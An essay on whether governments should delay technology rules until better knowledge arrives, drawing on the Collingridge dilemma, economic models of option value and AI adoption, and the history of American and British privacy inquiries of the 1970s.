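# Waiting to Learn Before Regulating: The Record in Computing and AI Policy

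## What a wait-and-learn position promises and how to check it

A wait-and-learn position is the view that a government should delay a rule because the knowledge needed to write it well is coming. Experts have taken this view of computing since the 1970s, applying it to computer databanks, encryption, privacy on the commercial internet, driverless cars and, most recently, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The 2024 veto of California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of such models, is a current example. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, attributes the position's appeal to uncertainty, which strongly tempts governments to wait until the technology's path is clearer.

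People who take a wait-and-learn position predict that the missing knowledge will come and that the government will then be able and willing to act. After enough years, anyone can check whether each prediction was right. This makes the position easier to test than most views about regulation, provided the test excludes people who only sound as if they hold it.

### Neighbouring positions

A wait-and-learn position and opposition to regulation on principle are hard to tell apart from outside, because both recommend no rule every year. Somebody who believes that courts and markets will always handle a technology better than a regulator would give that advice whatever the evidence showed. A wait-and-learn position can show that it differs by including a trigger, which is a finding, named in advance, that would end the waiting and bring a stated response. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025),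 in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point to tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985 as debates in which calls for better evidence helped to delay regulation and protect an industry. Advice to wait without a trigger may be sincere, but its audience has no way to check.

Pausing the technology itself is a different proposal from delaying rules, and nearly the opposite way of learning. The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, where scaling up a technology generates information about its effects, from learning by waiting, where the scale stays fixed and understanding improves with time. Delaying a rule leaves companies free to scale up, so society does much of its learning by doing and risks building up something harmful that it cannot reverse. A pause relies on waiting alone and gives up any gains the technology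 would have brought in the meantime. The best-known pause is the one that leading biologists placed on certain recombinant DNA experiments in the early 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recounts that research laboratories everywhere observed it, and that work resumed under agreed restrictions after a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. By contrast, according to Vermeer, even many signatories of a 2023 call for a pause in AI development ignored it.

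A precautionary position starts from the same ignorance but makes early regulation the default. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The legal scholar Edward Parson goes further in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, proposing that governments sometimes impose more controls than they can yet justify in detail, then tighten or loosen them with experience. A precautionary government may therefore learn just as much as one that waits. The two camps disagree about which rules should apply during the learning, and both can appeal to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

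### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic statement of the difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects: people must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). The information problem arises early in a technology's life, when people can still change it but don't know its harmful effects. The power problem arises later, when the effects are plain but "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

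Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or how driving would reshape social life. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but changing the car meant changing many other things that had come to depend on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling connect it with the economist Brian Arthur's later term "lock-in", which means that products, investments or habits have grown around a technology so that changing it has become expensive.

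The internet is an example from computing. Its designers wrote the first protocols for a small community of users who trusted one another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed. Researchers were publishing warnings about computer security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count connected machines, and it got out of hand and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The courts convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and commercial networks grew on top of them. The information problem had eased long before anyone dealt with the power problem, and Bommasani and colleagues judge that by the early 2000s the chance to secure the foundations had passed.

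Under the dilemma, every year of delay eases the information problem but worsens the power problem, so advice to wait is sound only if the first eases faster than the second worsens. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI, and add that a government that acts too early can entrench an ineffective intervention.

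Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. He gave up on prediction and instead advised governments and engineers to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that someone can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure all make a technology harder to correct, which is why he distrusted nuclear power. By the same criteria, a protocol shared by millions of machines is hard to correct, unlike a single computer program.

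Croy points out that this remedy still requires some ability to predict. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and early on nobody knows how much to spend on it. If no one in 1908 could foresee the car's effect on air quality, no one could work out how much to spend on monitoring air quality either. Croy thinks some prediction is possible, because what people know about most technologies falls somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

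The historical record supports that middle view. Parson reviewed roughly forty years of environmental and safety risks and concluded that experience refutes the strict version of the dilemma, but that the tension is real and widespread. Control succeeded most often where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with the exhaust from a new engine, whose chemistry regulators already understood. Even then, governments usually let the harm grow before controlling it, which works only if the damage is reversible. Parson thinks civil aviation and nuclear power went better than their critics had feared because a few competent operators ran the systems and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules. The hard cases were newly discovered mechanisms of harm, effects that depend on how people choose to use a technology, and technologies with no clear boundary, such as artificial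 intelligence. Much of computing belongs with the hard cases, because whether a database or a language model does good or harm depends on how people use it.

### Five questions for each case

Five questions turn the forecast inside a wait-and-learn position into something that a historical case can confirm or refute.

1. What knowledge did the advocates of delay promise, who were they, and by when did they expect it?
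2. Who had the job of producing it?
3. Did it arrive?
4. Was the window for action still open at that point? The window is the time during which a government can still adopt a rule and the rule can still change the outcome at a tolerable cost.
5. Did the government use what it had learned?

The first question matters because a promise can be too vague to break. There will be "more research" by any date, but anyone can check whether a measured error rate or a count of accidents exists by then.

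The party best placed to produce the knowledge is often the one a rule would restrain. Bommasani and colleagues give tobacco as an example. Solid evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. Manufacturers confirmed the harm in their own research while supporting organisations that would call for further studies. The first American regulation, in 1966, required a single line of warning on the packet. Genus and Stirling recall a case that required no conspiracy, which Collingridge named the Kehoe problem. Kehoe was the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. His findings set a wrong limit for safe exposure, and nobody in the field seriously challenged them.

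The third question also needs care, because a channel for gathering knowledge can look successful without producing any. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, Michael Frank's paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives an example from cybersecurity. A federal programme for sharing information about threats signed up many businesses and looked like a success, but a 2020 inspector general's report found that few of them had shared anything useful.

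### How a window closes

A "no" to the fourth question can mean two different things. Sometimes the window for regulating closes for technical reasons. The equipment is already in place, or the know-how has spread too widely to take back, so a rule would achieve little even if everyone wanted it. The internet's early protocols come close to this. Vermeer notes that governments have found software and knowledge much harder to control than physical things, since a leak is irreversible and others can rediscover the same result. The window for regulating a technology made mostly of code may therefore close the day the code is published.

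At other times the rule would still work but has lost its political support. CSIS describes American social media regulation this way. In 2015, 74 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. The parties' views began to diverge after the 2016 election, and by the early 2020s Democrats wanted legal changes that would lead platforms to remove more content, while Republicans wanted the opposite. By then the public had learned a good deal about the platforms' effects, but this did not help produce a law. Political windows can also reopen. Parson observes that advocates of pollution control often lost the first round or two and won later, as the harm grew and the cost of controls fell, so any claim that a window has closed for political reasons should say when that judgment was made.

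Sometimes the window for regulating stays open and nobody uses it. CSIS gives the example of American law on liability for faulty software. Courts and Congress had left it poorly defined since the industry's early years, and companies settled most disputes through licence agreements and private contracts. Nothing about the software prevented a legislature from writing a standard of care.

The three outcomes have different implications for the advice to wait. If a window closed for technical reasons before the knowledge came, the delay caused the harm. If it closed for political reasons, delay contributed, but so did elections and lobbying, which might also have undone an earlier rule. If a window stayed open but unused, lack of knowledge was probably never the main obstacle, so neither the promise of knowledge nor its arrival made much difference.

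### Rules on companies and powers for governments

People have argued for delaying two kinds of measure, and the results of delay should be assessed separately for each. The first kind restrains companies, for instance by requiring them to protect personal data. The second gives the government a new power, such as access to encrypted messages. The arguments for delay can sound the same in both cases (the technology is young, a mistake would do serious harm, more study is under way), although the people making them are often political opponents.

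Delaying a rule on companies also locks in different things from delaying a new government power. A company that faces no rule goes on selling, its customers adapt, and a later rule has more to undo. When a government goes without a new power, the product also spreads, which is a real loss to the agency that wanted access, but nobody builds the apparatus for using the power. Not having that apparatus can be very valuable. In Vermeer's account of encryption, American export controls led engineers to build deliberately weak options into security standards, and those options were still causing vulnerabilities years after the government had dropped the controls. An agency that loses an argument for a new power can return with another proposal or, as Vermeer reports of American efforts to insert back doors into cryptographic standards, look for other means.

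### Limits of arguing from cases

Computing policy offers perhaps a dozen well-documented episodes of this kind, which is far too few for statistical analysis, and they are not a random sample. Episodes become famous through a disaster or a long public dispute. Historians have had little reason to write about governments that waited, learned what they needed and passed an unremarkable but adequate rule, or about delays over harms that never occurred.

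Existing reviews show how much the choice of cases can shape the lesson. Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were already citing them in debates about AI and because they differ from one another. Vermeer concludes that nuclear-style international control may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, while the internet's light governance may suit AI that poses little risk. Genetic engineering is the closer model where AI is both accessible and dangerous, and encryption serves mainly as a warning. But Vermeer defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. That definition excludes harm that occurs because a government never adopted any controls, but a test of waiting needs to include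 such harm.

CSIS drew four lessons from the early internet and social media: content rules would break up bipartisan agreement on AI, competition authorities have adequate powers but a mixed record in court, the gap in software liability will reappear with AI, and voluntary sharing of risk information may need to be backed by binding rules. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* went back to printing, the railways and the telegraph, and opened with the clergymen and school boards who had seen the devil's work in each. A review that starts from false alarms, warnings about harms that turned out to be minor or imaginary, will tend to find that people worry too much. The Brookings advice is still balanced ("Don't panic and don't stand still"), and it recommends regulating a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. All three reviews examine which kinds of governance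 have worked, not whether promised knowledge arrived on time.

The choice of cases can also bias the conclusion in the other direction. Bommasani and colleagues deliberately chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This is a sensible way to study timing, but it also makes timing look decisive. They add that they do not mean to compare the motives of AI companies to those of tobacco or oil firms.

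Nobody can observe the internet that a stricter government would have produced in 1985, so Vermeer declines to say whether more public control would have made it better or worse, but suggests that its early governance might be a best case for private-sector leadership. Bommasani and colleagues see a missed opportunity in the same decades. One review prioritizes openness and innovation and the other security, and more facts about the period would not settle which is right.

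Even an agreed success can be the result of luck. Recombinant DNA research went ahead after Asilomar and no catastrophe followed, yet Parson concedes that this could be read as a gamble that happened to pay off. Verdicts can also become outdated. Before chatbots such as ChatGPT arrived, Brookings reassured readers that research on human-like AI was not advancing as fast as people feared. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a level the best models have since far surpassed.

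## Economic models of when waiting pays

Waiting is the better choice only when the chances of learning something and acting on it are good enough. A dozen disputed cases cannot settle how good those chances must be. Economists have worked on this question since the 1970s, first for decisions about forests and pollution and, since 2023, for AI. Their results conflict, mostly because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from and which mistakes people can undo.

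### Option value

An irreversible step needs a larger benefit to justify it when better information is on the way. For example, a government that cuts a road through a forest cannot put the forest back, but if it waits, it can still build the road next year. Suppose the road is worth 10 and the forest is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18. The forest's average value is 9, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours the road. But if the forest's true value will become clear within a year, a government that waits can build if the forest turns out to be worthless and keep it otherwise. It then gets either 10 or 18, an average of 14. If a year's delay costs little, building now makes sense only when the road is worth close to 18.

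Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed a case of this kind, a planned ring highway around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not risk-averse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that efficient policy in such cases "will generally involve some restriction of the activity". Environmental economists call the gain from learning before deciding quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, compares it with a related measure from the study of business investment.

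The gain from waiting depends on new information arriving. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* says that delay achieves nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. In the founding papers, the government delays the damaging activity, such as felling the forest. A wait-and-learn position delays the rule instead, and the same reasoning applies only to the extent that the rule is hard to undo.

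### Rules and harms that are hard to undo

Regulating and waiting often both have irreversible effects. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that the two irreversibilities "work in opposite directions". If a clean-air rule forces power stations to install scrubbers, repealing it will not recover the money, which is a reason to wait. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to act early, sometimes even when an ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects the policy.

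In Pindyck's basic model, the social cost of pollution changes randomly over time, and a government chooses when to pay a one-off, unrecoverable cost to stop emissions. Without uncertainty, it should act once the lasting damage from one more unit of emissions equals the cost of preventing it. Uncertainty multiplies this threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the social cost becomes more volatile. At a discount rate of 4 percent, with no trend in the social cost and volatility of 20 percent a year, γ equals 2, so the government should wait until the damage is twice the cost of preventing it.

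That result depends on the assumption that the policy's whole cost is sunk, or unrecoverable. According to Pindyck, the economist Charles Kolstad found that if none of the cost is sunk, faster learning calls for lower emissions at the start. If only part of it is sunk, faster learning can call for either lower or higher initial emissions.

The economist Sims notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility make environmental rules hard to reverse, and that this is often the larger of the two irreversibilities. This may not hold for computing, where a duty to report accidents doesn't require equipment like a pollution scrubber. But some computing rules do have lasting effects. American export controls, for example, led to weak encryption options that outlasted the controls.

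### A two-period example

A small calculation combines both irreversibilities. A rule costs society 10 in each period that it is in force, and it prevents all harm from a technology that has a 0.3 probability of being harmful. If the technology is harmful and unregulated, it does damage of 20 in the first period and 60 in the second, when more people use it. After the first period, everyone learns whether it is harmful, and the government can still adopt a rule with probability *q*.

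| Choice | Cost if harmless (probability 0.7) | Cost if harmful (probability 0.3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, and can still act | 0 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 9 |
| Wait, and can no longer act | 0 | 20 + 60 = 80 | 24 |
| Act now, repeal possible | 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 13 |
| Act now, repeal impossible | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 20 |

The expected cost of waiting is 24 − 15*q*. Without a rule, expected damage is 6 in the first period and 18 in the second, for a total of 24. If the technology is harmful, a timely rule costs 10 and prevents damage of 60, saving 50. The probability of harm is 0.3, so the expected saving is 15. Acting now costs 10 in the first period. If repeal is possible, the government keeps the rule only if the technology is harmful, which adds an expected 3, for a total of 13. If repeal is impossible, the government pays another 10 whatever it learns, for a total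 of 20.

Waiting therefore beats a repealable rule only if *q* exceeds 11/15 (about 0.73), and a permanent rule only if *q* exceeds 4/15 (about 0.27). The first threshold is demanding because *q* is the probability that the window for action is still open and that the government then uses it. If each has an 85 percent chance, *q* is about 0.72, and waiting narrowly loses to the repealable rule.

The example also shows that expecting to learn the truth is a weaker reason to wait than it seems. If nobody ever learned the truth, a government with a rule in place would keep it in the second period, because 10 is less than the expected damage of 18, and its losses would total 20. If the government learns the truth and can repeal the rule, the expected total falls to 13, so the knowledge is worth 7. The same knowledge is worth only 7*q* to a government that waited, since it is useless if the window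 has closed, and nothing to a government with a permanent rule. The prospect of learning is therefore a reason to prefer waiting to a permanent rule, but not to a rule that can be repealed. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a similar general condition: the case for keeping options open holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

The figures are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the probability of harm is 10 percent instead of 30, waiting is the best option even when the government has no chance of acting later. At 50 percent, waiting is at best as good as a repealable rule. People who agree about the logic can still disagree about the advice because they estimate the risk differently.

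### When knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. In their model, each of the economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may carry a hidden danger, which they call a disaster. If the danger exists, it strikes at a random date and damages every sector then using the technology, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. For example, they suggest that language models in secondary schools might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

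The model's conclusions also depend on two other assumptions. The first is that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, so a more productive system does more harm when it goes wrong. The second is that society learns simply because time passes, so every year without a disaster makes one less likely, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology.

A sector should adopt a new technology when the extra output outweighs the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance that the sector then can't stop using the technology, and the size of the lasting loss. If every sector adopted at once, a disaster would trap many of them, so the least dangerous sectors should go first and others should follow as confidence grows. Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates because each halving of the remaining probability of disaster makes the technology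 acceptable in more sectors than the previous halving did.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability that a disaster is coming at 20 percent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves at 2 percent a year and the new one at 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves faster, at 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

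There are two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. Potential damage grows with capability. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a few years' delay at the start loses little of it. Both reasons depend on the damage being so large that a sector would abandon the technology after a disaster if it could. If the technology would still be worth using after a disaster, faster growth can favour faster adoption. Even in the main model, faster growth favours slower adoption only after an initial period, during which the new technology's growing lead can outweigh these reasons.

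Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports controlling a technology early rather than waiting to learn before making rules. Because private companies bear only part of the damage, they adopt the technology too soon, and possibly in the wrong order across sectors. For example, a social media company may profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Taxes tailored to each sector would correct this, but a government would need very detailed information to set them. A simpler measure is to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors for a fixed time and leave the other sectors free to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some version of this measure is always better than no regulation, provided companies in every sector bear less than the full damage.

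### When knowledge comes only with use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, challenged Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning. He calls their process "lab learning" because evidence of harm can appear even if nobody has adopted the technology. In his alternative, harms come to light only when people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

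Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if harmful, also does damage of 2 in each. A government that puts the chance of harm at 60 percent would reject it if it could learn nothing, since the expected loss is 0.2 per period. But suppose full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the government can then withdraw it. The government loses an expected 0.2 in the first period and gains an expected 0.4 in the second, because there is a 40 percent chance that the technology is safe and yields 1. Full adoption is then the better choice, even though the government thinks harm is more likely than not.

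If adoption is irreversible, the same reasoning leads to caution. In this example, a government that puts the chance of harm at 40 percent would adopt fully if it could learn nothing. If it can learn through use but cannot withdraw, its best choice is to start at three quarters of full scale. Gans calls a government optimistic if expected benefits exceed expected damage before any learning, and pessimistic otherwise. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption in his model.

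| Source of knowledge | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the technology | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster or unchanged if pessimistic |
| Laboratory study | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The French economist Christophe Charlier had found a related exception to the theory of option value. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, he showed that the case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

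Learning by use also changes the two-period example. Suppose people can learn whether the technology is harmful only by using it, and the rule stops them from using it. A government that acts now then never finds out and keeps the rule, at a cost of 20 rather than 13, so waiting is better whenever *q* exceeds 0.27. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger when the alternative is a ban than when it is a rule that requires companies to report accidents, because under a reporting rule people keep using the technology and producing evidence.

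The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory study works when test conditions resemble conditions in use, as with medicines and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial but have much broader effects once everyone has adapted to it. Wide use doesn't guarantee quick learning either, because some side effects become visible only with time, as Koh and Sanguanmoo point out. When a harm is slow to appear, rapid adoption mostly increases the number of people exposed before anyone finds out.

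Decision makers can also choose something between full adoption and none. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies deciding whether to install AI systems, includes pilots, which cost a limited amount and teach a company something without committing it. It also repeats an older warning that not every staged decision counts as an option. To hold an option, the decision maker needs a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a real decision to make when the time comes. A government that would face overwhelming opposition to any later rule does not hold one.

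### Liability, taxes and bans

If learning requires use, a government still has to decide how to control harm while people are learning. A later working paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024), compares four tools: a ban on adopting a technology, a ban on research to improve it, a tax equal to its known harm, and liability, under which those responsible pay afterwards for any harm. The model has two rival technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful, and the government introduces these measures only after one of them proves harmful.

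Liability ranked best, followed by the tax, the ban on adoption and the ban on research, although some neighbouring pairs can tie. The research ban is worst because people can go on using the harmful version that already exists. The tax is better than the adoption ban because it allows for a harmful technology advancing until its benefits exceed its damage. Liability is better still because it also affects the rival technology, whose safety nobody has established. The tax applies only to proven harm, but a company that may have to pay damages later takes suspected harm into account today.

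The ranking depends heavily on how large the harm is and how it grows. Gans mainly studied technologies whose harm exceeds their benefit at first but not after improvement, and assumed that improvement leaves the harm unchanged. Further research on a dangerous technology can therefore be worthwhile. If damage grows with capability, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, improving a technology whose harm exceeds its benefit cannot make it worthwhile. Gans accepts that very large harms strengthen the case for bans.

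Liability has practical weaknesses too. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages loses force in the cases where the harm would be greatest. Somebody must also trace the harm to its source, and a legislature may still have to write the standard that courts apply, as it would for faulty software in the United States.

### Who learns and who acts

In most of these models, the decision maker receives new knowledge automatically. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society as a whole observes whether a disaster has happened, and Gans assumes that the government receives the signal of harm directly. In practice, a company may see the accident reports years before a regulator does, and may have reasons to keep them private.

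Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company that knows at least as much as the regulator and gains more from success or loses less from harm than society does. They show that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as its own information improves. A company that chooses to stay below the cap is reacting to risks that matter even more to society, so its caution does no harm. The regulator doesn't need to know everything the company knows for the cap to work, but if it learns nothing, it has no new evidence for adjusting the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set such limits and how to enforce them.

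Waiting also produces no knowledge unless somebody does the research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) modelled a company that divides its computing power among customers, more capable models and safety research. The numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In this scenario, safety research must cut the danger from the final model by a factor of about 57 to meet a monthly limit on risk. That takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to it, and development may last no more than 30 months. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, it would take at least 34 months or so, and the company could not meet both the risk limit and the deadline. Li Gan notes that no one has measured this productivity.

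The models' most optimistic assumptions are about what happens after the evidence arrives. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that every sector able to abandon a harmful technology does so immediately. In Gans's first model the government withdraws a reversible technology as soon as harm appears. Gans recognises elsewhere that regulators may be unable to commit to a future policy, and Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a policy that a regulator would still want to carry out later. But even a government that wants to enforce a rule may lack the votes to pass it. The two-period example represents this difficulty with *q*, and none of these papers estimates how large *q* has been in practice.

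## Official inquiries: computer databanks and privacy, 1969 to 1984

Computer databanks provide an early test of whether governments act once they have the knowledge they waited for. In the 1960s, government agencies and private organisations announced plans to merge all the information they held on each individual, and critics warned that computers would destroy privacy. The United States and Britain both turned to official inquiries, five of which reported between 1972 and 1978.

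### The Westin project

The largest factual study came from the US National Academy of Sciences, whose Project on Computer Databanks ran for three years under Alan Westin, a professor of public law at Columbia University. Westin summarised it in the magazine Computers and Automation (1973). The project's staff visited 55 of the organisations most advanced in computing, including the FBI's National Crime Information Center, Bank of America and the Kaiser-Permanente health plan. More than 1,500 organisations replied to a mail survey. The staff also collected documents on the record systems of over 500 organisations and compared developments in 23 other countries.

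Critics feared that computers would lead organisations to collect more intrusive information, to merge files they had kept apart and to share them with new recipients. Westin's team found that this was not yet happening in the great majority of the 55 organisations. Most had carried their old rules over to the new machines, including their rules on whether people could inspect their own records. Even the most computerised organisations kept their most sensitive information on paper. The team thought that managers had added to public fears by boasting about their systems, and that many commentators had never looked at how the systems worked.

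This finding is stronger because the organisations were among the most advanced users of computers, where any effect should have appeared first. But organisations that agree to a visit may have less to hide than those that refuse.

Westin's team expected computers to become better and cheaper through the rest of the 1970s, but not in ways that would change the basic problem. They thought the most important development would be easier and cheaper sharing of data between organisations, and they were right. By 1974 the federal government's purchasing agency was seeking bids for FEDNET, a network that would have linked the files of many departments, and in 1988 Congress had to regulate the matching of personal records between agencies. The team was less accurate in expecting the basic problem to stay the same, because personal computers went on sale later in the decade and let small organisations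 keep their own databanks.

Although Westin found little harm, the project's report called for new legislation in the mid-1970s, including a right for people to see and challenge government records about them, and clear limits on sharing. Westin told Congress in 1974 that delaying even a year or two would let major systems for welfare, health insurance and criminal records go ahead in forms that would be extremely costly to alter. He was warning about lock-in six years before Collingridge's book. Some in the industry agreed. Henderson (1972), a vice president of the computer maker Honeywell, wrote in *The Growing Threat to Privacy Posed by Computer Data Banks* that corrective action generally costs more the longer people postpone it.

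### Why Congress left companies for later

Congress passed privacy laws in the mid-1970s, but they dealt almost entirely with the federal government's own files. In 1973, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a Department of Health, Education, and Welfare report by a federal advisory committee, had proposed a much broader law. It recommended a Code of Fair Information Practice for every automated system of personal data, public or private. The code would ban secret systems and let people find out what their records contained, correct them and prevent their use for a new purpose without consent. Organisations would have to ensure that data were reliable and guard against misuse, and violations would carry civil and criminal penalties. Most of the committee's members had probably started without any sense of urgency, but they changed their minds as they heard more than 100 witnesses.

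The Senate bill that became the Privacy Act of 1974 originally covered all government and private organisations, under a board with regulatory powers. The Senate Committee on Government Operations removed most private organisations from the bill and explained why in *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974). The committee had ample evidence of abuse by government. The Army had put information about peaceful dissenters into at least four computers, and the Watergate hearings had just revealed improper access to personal files. The committee said it lacked the time and investigators to build a full hearing record on companies and draft the complex law needed to cover them.

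The American Civil Liberties Union wanted total coverage, and pointed out that the five largest credit-reporting companies held files on 54 million people. Business representatives cited the limited evidence and the cost of compliance, and most either supported a study or did not oppose one. Westin, who had warned against delay, took a middle position. He thought it impractical and dangerous to regulate tens or hundreds of thousands of private files at once, and proposed a commission to inspect companies' actual practices.

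The senators had chosen to wait and learn more before regulating companies. They relayed expert advice that privacy advocates needed to know much more about information systems before they could propose constructive regulation. The final Act bound federal agencies and created a temporary Privacy Protection Study Commission to advise on extending its rules. Congress had therefore said what it wanted to know and had given the commission about two years to find out. But it did not say which findings would lead to which law.

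### What the study commission learned

Many in business expected the extension. *The Debate on Information Privacy*, published in the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer in December 1975, said that privacy regulations were on the way. At least six states had already passed privacy laws, and a bill before Congress would have covered every type of organisation.

The study commission began work in June 1975. It held 60 days of hearings and meetings, heard over 300 witnesses and reported in July 1977. In the Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), the commissioners advised against extending the Act in its existing form, for several reasons:

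- Competition for customers and legal liability could push companies to protect privacy, while agencies felt much weaker incentives.
- Private organisations kept records in too many different ways for uniform rules.
- Uniform rules would give government an unprecedented role in monitoring flows of information throughout society.
- Some of the Act's provisions made no sense for private bodies. Its limits on recording how people exercise their First Amendment rights might even be unconstitutional if applied to all of them.
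- The Act needed repair before it would work properly even within the federal government.

The Act's worst fault was a definition that limited most of its protections to systems from which an agency retrieved records by name, number or some other identifier. A computer could also find an official by searching for hair colour, sex and job title. Records that an agency retrieved only in this way fell outside those protections, and the commissioners reported that such searches were becoming more common.

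They also learned what the Act cost. In 1974 the Office of Management and Budget had predicted $200 million to $300 million a year, plus $100 million to get started. In 1977 it put actual spending at about $29 million before the Act took effect and $37 million in the first year of operation. The expected controversy over patients' access to medical records had not developed either. Gans's point that some knowledge comes only with use therefore applies to rules as well as to technologies, since a year of operation showed that the forecast of annual costs was more than five times too high. However, federal agencies' costs are only a rough guide to what companies would have paid, and agencies may have spent less partly because they complied half-heartedly. The Privacy Protection Study Commission called their compliance "neither deplorable nor exemplary".

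The commissioners made 162 recommendations, with separate rules for fields such as banking, insurance and medical care, instead of proposing one general law. Members of Congress introduced some 200 bills that drew on these recommendations, according to *Privacy Protection*, a report for the Congressional Research Service (Relyea, 2005). An effort to pass rules for insurance and medical records failed in the last days of the 96th Congress, at the end of 1980, and the strong opposition discouraged further attempts for several years. Separate rules may have made defeat more likely, since each industry could concentrate on opposing the bill that affected it.

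Congress later passed some narrower laws. It restricted federal access to bank records in 1978. In 1980 it gave the Office of Management and Budget the job of monitoring compliance with the Privacy Act, and in 1988 it amended the act to cover computer matching. These laws all governed federal agencies, but Congress had asked the commission mainly about organizations outside the federal government. The laws that bound companies each covered one kind of record, such as cable subscriptions in 1984 and video rentals in 1988.

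### The Younger Committee

In Britain, a detailed bill preceded any inquiry. Kenneth Baker, a member of Parliament, introduced a Data Surveillance Bill in 1969. It would have required computer users to notify a registrar of what they were doing and given individuals copies of the information held about them. Lloyd (1988), in *Data Processing and Individual Freedom*, a doctoral thesis on British data protection law, notes that the bill would have put Britain ahead of the rest of the world, including Sweden, which passed the first national law in 1973. The bill had little chance of passing. In May 1970 the government appointed a committee on privacy under Sir Kenneth Younger.

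The committee could study only the private sector. It twice asked to examine government as well, but first a Labour and then a Conservative home secretary refused. It advertised nationally for evidence and received 214 letters, half of them about matters outside its remit, according to The Economist's *Law on Privacy*. In its 1972 report, the committee said it could not conclude that private-sector computers were a threat to privacy at that time. It recommended ten principles for handling personal data, such as collecting only what a stated purpose requires. It also proposed an independent standing body, with members from inside and outside the computer industry, to gather information about computer practices and suggest further laws. The Economist thought this watchdog would be too large. The National Council for Civil Liberties, in a news report on Papers Past, complained that the committee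 had failed to address "creeping data pollution".

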